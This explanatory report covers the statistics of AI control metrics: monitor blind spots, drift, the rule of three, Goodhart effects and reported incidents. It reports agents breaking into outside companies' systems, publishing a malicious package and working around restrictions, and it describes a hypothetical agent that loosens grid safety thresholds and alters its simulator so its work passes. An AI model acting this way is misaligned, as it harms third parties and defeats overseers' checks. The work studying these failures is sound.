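Zhong's team addressed the semantic gap by leaving the judgement to people. Their tool compares groups of runs, such as one model's runs and other models' runs on the same test. An AI model summarises each action, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person reads a few examples from each highlighted area and decides whether the actions are a problem.

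Across three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total, the tool's suggested reading order led to a confirmed case within about four actions on average. Random reading took 6 to 23 times as long. The tool also exposed a flaw in the programming benchmark Commit0, which had left the original code in the project's history. After the maintainers removed that code, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

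This is good evidence that anomalies can help people discover new kinds of misbehaviour. But the time to a first discovery doesn't show how many harmful actions remain unseen, so it isn't a detection rate. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that misbehaviour equally common in every group produces little contrast between groups.

### Drift

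As normal activity changes over time (drift), an old baseline produces false alarms. A change of model can have the same effect immediately. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor calibrated on one small open-weight model and then used on another with matching tasks. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.53, which rose to 0.89 after recalibration on the second model. New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one detector knew, its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

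Retraining the baseline on recent traffic, the obvious remedy, can hide a slow change that would have raised an alert if it had happened at once. Suppose the shop's agent sends 10% more data each month, while the number of tool calls stays at 50. With the original baseline, the average run crosses the threshold in the sixth month, at about 3.5 MB. If the shop instead retrains every month on the previous month's runs, and the standard deviation stays at 0.5 MB, the average run is never more than 1.2 standard deviations above the baseline that year. It therefore never raises an alert, even though the agent is sending more than three times as much data after twelve months.

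Retraining on a longer history only delays the problem. The detector built by Liu and colleagues never discards a relationship it has learned between tools. If a harmful sequence enters the training traces, the detector's order check will keep accepting it, however many good traces follow.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), which describes a detector of changes in an agent's behaviour, puts two checks on retraining. Users label alerts as true or false, and the system tests each proposed baseline against the original before adopting it. The labels cover only activity that raised an alert, so they can't correct what the detector missed. The shop could also keep its original baseline running beside the new one. In the sixth month the original baseline would flag the extra data, but someone would still have to check whether it was product photographs or customer records.

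## What zero or a few recorded failures show

Serious failures are rare, so many control metrics will be zero in most months. A recorded zero can mean that nothing failed, that something failed and nobody detected it, or that nobody kept the evidence.

Anthropic recorded no failures by production models in one of its tests, and the evidence that this count was accurate is fairly convincing. The test was a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with a task that an agent could finish only by carrying out the attack. None of the eight production models did so. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, so the test could produce and record the behaviour.

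A monitor can also miss a failure when the record is complete. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In Anthropic's replays, one monitor missed the incident, flagging only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% after Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, including its claims that this was a simulation, from the transcript.

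Zero recorded flags can mean that flags weren't being logged, as with Anthropic's contractor traffic. People hired by outside vendors talk to the company's models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, one setting switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the log of what they flagged for all of this traffic. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in that time, and the log would have shown zero flags whatever they typed.

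Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is much better evidence than an empty log, but The Next Web describes staff checks only of flagged transcripts, and these can't show what Sonnet 5 missed.

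Anthropic concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about had become more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". thezvi agrees that this is the right concern, and notes that such mistakes tend to last a long time. Regularly sending a harmless test message through each platform and checking that it appeared in the log would have exposed this gap within days.

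### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each conversation in full, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It found agents that worked around restrictions to finish their tasks, but in five months it raised no alert at the highest severity.

Missing logs are unlikely to explain this zero, because coverage was almost complete. It is harder to tell how much the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence is that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, and more. If employees reported *k* incidents and the monitor caught all of them, the lower 95% limit on its detection rate *d* is the value at which *d*ᵏ = 0.05. This limit is 74% for 10 reports and 95% for 59.

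Even a large number of reports would test the monitor only on misbehaviour that people notice. Suppose there were 100 conspicuous violations and 100 hidden ones, and the monitor caught all the conspicuous ones but only 10 of the hidden ones. If employees reported 20 violations, all conspicuous, the monitor would have caught every reported violation, yet its detection rate across all 200 would be 55%. An agent that was deliberately sabotaging its work would try to hide it from both employees and the monitor, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the monitor catches the most serious cases.

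The 99.9% figure also applied only to coding traffic. OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation system that, according to an employee, was not monitored by default.

### The rule of three

Suppose that logging and detection are perfect, and that *n* runs contain no failure. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean record this long would happen only 5% of the time:

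(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

**upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand runs without a failure put the limit at 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million. Much worse agents can often pass a shorter test. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure.

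A few failures raise the limit but don't make it useless. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A company that finds one failure in its three million runs can therefore claim a rate below 1.6 in a million. To claim a rate below one in a million, it would need about 4.7 million runs with no more than that one failure.

If the monitor examines only some runs or misses some failures, the limit rises in proportion:

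**upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × coverage × detection rate)**

Suppose the invented company records no violations in a million runs, with 25% coverage and a 90% detection rate. The upper limit on its violation rate is then 3 ÷ 225,000, or about 13 per million, instead of the 3 per million it would be with full coverage and perfect detection. Anthropic's contractor log had an effective detection rate of zero, so the formula divides by zero and the empty log sets no limit.

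The same arithmetic applies to the simulated attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's margin of error for the 38%, roughly 26% to 52%, is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, the upper limit for each would be about 6%. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Calculating an upper limit from that result would require the number of runs scanned and the share of such attacks that the scan would catch.

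### Runs that share a scenario

Test runs are rarely independent. Developers often repeat each scenario many times, and an agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. The correlation between two runs of the same scenario, written ρ, measures this effect. At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 every run of a scenario has the same outcome.

With *m* runs per scenario, this correlation makes the variance of the measured failure rate 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ times as large as it would be for independent runs. The runs are therefore worth only as much as a smaller independent sample:

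**effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)**

For 100,000 clean runs drawn equally from 100 scenarios, *m* is 1,000. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 100,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 990, and the upper limit rises from 0.003% to 0.3%.

An example shows why the loss is so large. Suppose that an agent fails a tenth of the time in 3% of all possible scenarios and never fails in the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.3%, and the correlation is about 0.1. A random sample of 100 scenarios has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of including none of the dangerous ones, and then no number of repeats will produce a failure.

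| Test, with ρ = 0.1 | Total runs | Effective sample | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 scenarios, run once each | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 10,000 scenarios, run 10 times each | 100,000 | About 52,600 | 0.006% |
| 100 scenarios, run 1,000 times each | 100,000 | About 990 | 0.3% |
| 100 scenarios, run 10,000 times each | 1,000,000 | About 1,000 | 0.3% |

Running the same 100 scenarios ten times as often adds almost no evidence, so a developer with a fixed budget should usually spend it on new scenarios. The developer can't estimate ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from a clean record because there are no failures to compare, and has to guess it from milder misbehaviour or from older models. If ρ were 1, the upper limit on the failure rate for 100 scenarios would be 3%.

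The choice of scenarios can matter more than this arithmetic. In one set of simulated tasks that could not be finished without probing or breaking the sandbox, Anthropic recorded escape attempts by Mythos 5.1 in 0% of runs. In Siren, the company's other escape test, the same model made unjustified use of outside material in 12.7% of scenarios.

Ordinary traffic is clustered too. The 133 million contractor exchanges came from about 50,000 people, and someone who wanted help with a weapon would probably have asked more than once. If the search of the transcripts missed nothing, and the contractors are treated as a sample of people who might be given such access, the upper limit is about one misuser in 17,000 people. Treating the exchanges as independent would instead give a limit of one in 44 million exchanges.

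### Proving very high reliability

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued from this kind of arithmetic that testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates. For software such as aircraft flight controls, the target could be one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Their argument can be put in terms of runs. Suppose that before testing, someone considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *k* will also be clean is

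**(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1)**

A million clean runs give only about an even chance that the next million will be clean. A 95% chance would require about 19 million clean runs first. Someone who started out more optimistic would calculate a higher chance, but mostly because of that optimism. Littlewood and Strigini examined other sources of confidence, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof, and concluded that none could justify claims as extreme as the aircraft target.

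Unlike aircraft manufacturers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so three million runs are feasible for a large company, at least if the runs are short. But the calculation assumes that the system stays the same and that the test resembles real use. A new model, a new tool or a different mix of tasks weakens the old evidence, and developers change all three several times a year.

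A rate of one in a million may also be too high. At a million runs a month, it means about one serious failure every month. That might be tolerable if the failure alters a customer record, but not if it causes an irreversible disaster.

### Anthropic's incident review

Anthropic's 2026 search for incidents shows how hard it is to interpret a handful of failures. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests and stopped running new ones. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs.

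| Model | Runs | What happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional one and took data from its systems | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published the malicious package, then used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's systems | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application, and stopped after concluding that it was real | July |
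| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outsider's system after trying and failing to end its task | August |

Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents by the time it published the report, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found them while assembling material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts.

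The wider search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but it is also compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it designed the search. In the follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, periods and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

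thezvi uses the case against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model, since the company noticed nothing until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This is a fair objection to the monitoring of these tests. However, thezvi also writes that Claude had open internet access 141,006 times, when in fact Anthropic selected those runs because access was possible.

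The incidents do not give a reliable failure rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The models behaved no better in the second case, but the rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic searched more transcripts.

A rate that described a model would have to separate two things:

**share of runs with an incident = share of runs with a dangerous situation × share of those in which the model does harm**

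The dangerous situation here combined an open network with a task that the model could not finish as intended. Nobody has published how many of the 141,006 runs were like that, so the second share, which reflects the model's propensity, can't be calculated. Four of the incident runs were repeats of one exercise with the same real company as the victim, so they are not four independent failures.

Pooling results from several models can also hide large differences between them. In AISI's hacking challenge from the same month, 10 of 122 runs (8%) across several models led to unsanctioned action against real targets, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of those in 43 runs (21%), which leaves one in 79 (1.3%) for the other models, so the pooled rate describes neither group well.

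### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Repeating the existing tests without a failure, however many times, would not have shown how the models behave in that situation.

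The tests were also too imprecise to settle a decision about training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse for alignment, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

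After the incidents, Anthropic built the missing exercise in simulation and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If each model had 150 runs, the sampling error for the two newer models is about ±7 percentage points, so the test can't show which of them is better. Both improved on Mythos 5 by far more than chance could explain.

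Opus 4.7 scored 22% in the same exercise. It accounted for four of the seven real incident runs and Mythos 5 for only one, so ranking the models by incident runs would have put them in the wrong order, at least for this kind of situation.

These percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. An automated auditor adapted each test to draw out harmful actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work involves an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way.

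### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A replication can measure only failures that are already known. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in a test. Their method relies on the variation in a model's answers, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if sent again. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A hundred queries may all get safe answers even though some have a much higher elicitation probability than others.

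The method first measures this probability for a few hundred test queries and picks out the ten highest. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, to estimate how much riskier the worst query will be in a larger collection. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The theory suggests that, for large *n*,

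**log(−log *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *a* − *b* × log *n***

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest probabilities and extend the line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

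| Number of queries | Expected elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

A deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the probability that one query elicits a harmful answer. With 10,000 queries at 0.01% each, the chance is 63%.

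The team tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, it forecast the probability that the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce harmful text. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would contain a particular harmful text. Based on 1,000 queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

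Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts had smaller errors, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

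The forecasts depend on the riskiest queries following the predicted pattern. Each line is fitted to only ten of these queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The team checked the forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, while a popular model answers billions of queries. The method also doesn't account for attackers who change their approach after seeing how the model responds.

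Measuring elicitation probabilities can also take a lot of computation. Most of the experiments looked for one exact piece of text, whose probability a developer can calculate directly from the model. But harmful behaviour by an agent can take many forms over dozens of actions, so the developer would have to repeat whole runs many times to estimate its probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to sample rare outputs and suggests that its estimates could be used in these forecasts.

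The most restrictive assumption is that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity tests did not meet it, because they included no exercise like the ones that went wrong. Forecasts based on those tests could have covered many more runs of the same exercises, but the tests provided no data on an impossible task with an open network.

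## Why a proxy and the underlying risk come apart

Small samples and unrepresentative tests make a metric inaccurate even when nobody is trying to improve it. Optimisation pressure is any process that selects for better values of the metric, whether through training, tuning, choice of test or staff incentives. It biases the errors in one direction because it tends to select cases where the metric makes the risk look lower than it is.

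The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

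Goodhart's version concerns a relationship between two quantities. For example, agents with fewer breach attempts might also do less harm, but that relationship may not hold once staff start working to reduce the count. Strathern's version is more absolute because it drops the words "tend to". Under both versions, a metric can stop being informative even if the underlying risk stays the same or falls.

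### The argument in four steps

1. The proxy tracks the underlying risk imperfectly.
2. Optimisation searches for good values of the proxy.
3. Some ways of reaching those values leave the risk untouched, and they cost less than the ways that reduce it.
4. Optimisation pressure therefore favours the ways that leave the risk untouched.

Most people accept that control metrics are imperfect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that better wording of the objective can't close the gap between what developers want and what training produces. Developers can't fully state what they want, and training with limited data and computing power doesn't fully achieve even what they do state. The argument so far doesn't establish how large the gap is.

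People can optimise a metric without intending to cheat. For example, a company that tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one with the lowest violation rate is optimising that rate. A metric that nobody acts on is under much less optimisation pressure.

A metric and the underlying risk diverge mainly because improving the metric is often easier than reducing the risk. A more lenient judge, for example, will lower any violation rate without making the system safer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code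 still passes. Both steps are easier than making the grid more reliable, and they make it more dangerous.

Sometimes the easiest way to improve a metric is to reduce the underlying risk. Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission requests, for example, and a team that has never examined its agents' violations can probably fix several in an afternoon. But real fixes get harder as the easy ones run out, while loosening a judge's threshold stays easy. The longer optimisation continues, the more likely it is that the easiest way to improve the metric does not reduce the risk.

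If all three premises hold, the metric will overstate the improvement. Showing that the risk rises also requires the premise that the easy methods either do damage themselves, as they do on the energy grid, or take effort away from something that was reducing risk.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. In the simplest, which they call regressional, selecting for a good score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a company tests 1,000 configurations of an agent (combinations of model, instructions and settings) on 200 runs each, and every configuration has a true violation rate of 2%. The chance that a configuration shows no violations is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so about 18 of them will have a perfect record. The company could adopt one of these and announce a violation rate of zero, though the true rate would still be 2%.

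Extremal failures occur because a relationship that holds under ordinary conditions may not hold at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's limit. The count of recorded breach attempts has a similar weakness. Among agents in working sandboxes, a lower count probably indicates better behaviour. But an open network can also bring the count to zero, so choosing the setup with the lowest count can mean choosing a broken sandbox.

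In a causal failure, someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. For example, teams with high monitoring coverage might have few incidents partly because they are careful teams that also configure their sandboxes well. If a manager orders every team to reach 99% coverage, monitoring increases but sandbox configuration does not improve, so incidents fall by less than expected from the earlier correlation. This can happen even if everyone measures coverage perfectly.

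Adversarial failures involve someone with different goals. An attacker who learns what an anomaly detector treats as normal can try to stay within it, so the detector's record still looks good. Incentives can also turn an organisation's own staff into adversaries. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the reward. A bonus for every anomaly reported could similarly lead staff to file many trivial reports.

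The mechanisms often occur together but need different responses. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that regressional errors are unavoidable when someone optimises a fixed, imperfect metric without limit. Limiting optimisation pressure or revising the metric can help with regressional and extremal errors. Manheim considers causal errors harder because people usually choose which actions a test allows with the causes already in mind, so the mistakes may appear only when a system acts more freely in the real world.

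### Choosing the best of 1,000 configurations

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that 1,000 configurations differ in their true safety *S*, and that a test adds an independent error *E*:

**proxy score *P* = *S* + *E***

Both *S* and *E* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and higher values mean greater safety. The variances of independent quantities add, so *P* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected proxy score is 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6.

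The expected true safety of a configuration with a given score is

**expected *S* = *P* × variance of *S* ÷ (variance of *S* + variance of *E*)**

Here the variances are equal, so half of the winner's score is real and half is luck. Its expected true safety is about 2.3.

| Configurations tested | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true safety | Safety of the safest configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
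| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the number of configurations grows, the winner's score overstates its safety by more, but its true safety also increases. The company is therefore right to choose the winner, though it should not trust the score. A second test of the winner with independent errors, preferably on new scenarios, would give a score of about 2.3 on average.

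When the test is noisier, the winner scores higher but is less safe. If the error variance is 4 instead of 1, the winner's expected proxy score rises to 7.2, while its expected true safety falls to 1.4.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions have light tails, so values far from the average are extremely rare. With heavier tails, very large errors are still uncommon but occur often enough to dominate a search for the best score.

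Suppose another test measures safety perfectly, except that one configuration in 1,000 has a logging fault, unrelated to how safe it is, that hides violations. The fault inflates the score by an amount that varies widely but always exceeds the real differences in safety, so the configuration with the worst fault scores highest.

| Configurations tested | Chance that at least one has the fault | Winner's expected true safety |
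|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

This test is exact for 99.9% of configurations. It beats the noisy test with 100 candidates, but with 10,000, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify such cases by what happens as the selection becomes ever stricter:

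| Case | What happens to the proxy and the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative among the top scores, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy becomes uninformative among the top scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The example with normal errors is benign. The two highest-scoring configurations may differ mainly in luck, but both are likely to be much safer than average. The logging fault is an example of the weak case, because the true safety of the highest-scoring configuration falls back to the average.

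In the strong case, the errors depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so selecting for a high score selects for bad outcomes. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in their example, so the thickness of the tail doesn't determine the outcome alone. An agent that hides its violations could create a similar dependence, since its violation rate would be most misleading when the agent was most dangerous.

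*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), an earlier paper, used the labels differently, calling further optimisation "weak" Goodhart if it is useless and "strong" if it is harmful. It also gives a rule of thumb for how selective one can be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the errors have a very heavy tail (a power law), selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. With the same correlation but normally distributed errors, the paper's formula implies that one can select roughly the top one in 50 billion before the proxy loses most of its value. A high correlation across all configurations is therefore weak evidence that the best-scoring one is safe.

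El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, and scored it with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the one with the highest measured score had a true value of 986, while the best available true value was 56,539. The model is very simple, and they present it only as suggestive.

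Heavy tails can also help. If a few configurations are far safer than the rest, and the proxy's errors are less extreme than these real differences, the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring configurations. Whether Goodhart's law holds therefore depends on the distributions of both the goal and the errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may differ. Control metrics look more exposed to large errors because a single fault can change the whole number. For example, a setting left Anthropic's log of flagged contractor messages empty.

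### What happened with reward models

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effects of taking this training too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models to score well on these proxies.

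The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In one method, a language model wrote *n* answers and the proxy picked the best. The gold score then followed

**gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)**

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would usually write, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with values up to 60,000. Training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for high-scoring answers, gave a slightly different formula with the same rise and fall.

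Regressional error with normal distributions can't explain why the gold score falls, because the score would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

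In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

Aouad and colleagues also studied how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data, a question the 2022 study had left open. In their theory and experiments, the score grows roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only 41%. Their formula fits the data well, although a formula with log *M* fits about equally well for the smallest proxies. They compare the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many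 draws from a normal distribution, which closely resembles the choice among 1,000 configurations.

A more accurate judge can be a worse training target. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that AI judges would prefer. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced models with higher peak ratings.

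Training raised the accuracy of one reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. A writing model trained against the improved judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a model trained against the original judge had a rating of 542.

The ratings came from another AI model rather than readers, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a judge that is accurate on a fixed set of transcripts will stay accurate under optimisation. Developers usually have this kind of evidence for the monitors they use on agents.

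### Paying for the work that is easy to count

Staff respond to metrics too. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an economics paper, considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, rewarding the measurable task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In one version of the model, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks, and the unmeasured task is essential to the employer. The employer then does best by paying a fixed wage.

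Suppose the invented company has a safety team that works 400 hours a week. The team spends 200 hours reducing known violations, which lowers the violation rate, and 200 hours looking for failures that no test covers. The easiest gains come first, so we can model the risk reduction from each task as the square root of the hours spent on it. The total reduction is √200 + √200 = 28.3 units.

The company then introduces a bonus for a lower violation rate. The team now works 500 hours a week but spends all of them on known violations, so the total reduction is √500 = 22.4 units. The violation rate falls without any cheating, but the company gets about a fifth less protection even though the team works harder. The team may even lose some of its bonus by searching for new failures, because each one it finds can add to the recorded violations.

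The effect is weaker when the tasks support each other. Better logging, for example, helps the team fix known violations and find new ones. Some staff will also keep looking for hidden failures because they care about finding them, even if the bonus doesn't reward it. But the company can't use the violation rate to check whether they are still looking.

### How much pressure a proxy can take

Moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy often works. In the example with normal errors, choosing the best of 1,000 configurations by proxy score achieves 71% of the gain that perfect measurement would allow. Gao and colleagues' gold score also rose before it fell.

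Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this point, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under their conditions, optimising even a proxy that contains very little information about what its designer wants can give better results than not optimising at all, if the designer limits the optimisation pressure. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist, but not how to find them.

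The same paper argues that fully optimising a fixed, outcome-based objective tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. This result depends on stronger assumptions. The main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is, although a second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value. In practice, models do learn something from training data about cases the data doesn't contain, so the theorem is better evidence that the danger is possible than of how soon it will arrive.

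Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation stops helping, so developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on it. Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments partly contradict this, because formulas fitted to weak optimisation predicted the effects of stronger optimisation. But Gao and colleagues had a gold score to compare each proxy with. A company has no such score for the underlying risk of its agents, so the argument is more convincing for control metrics.

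In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique, Neth distinguishes using a proxy from maximising it. Neth accepts that proxies can help people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. The problem arises when people maximise a proxy that omits something important and resources are limited. Under the assumptions of the model Neth uses, fully maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on that feature could raise the proxy instead.

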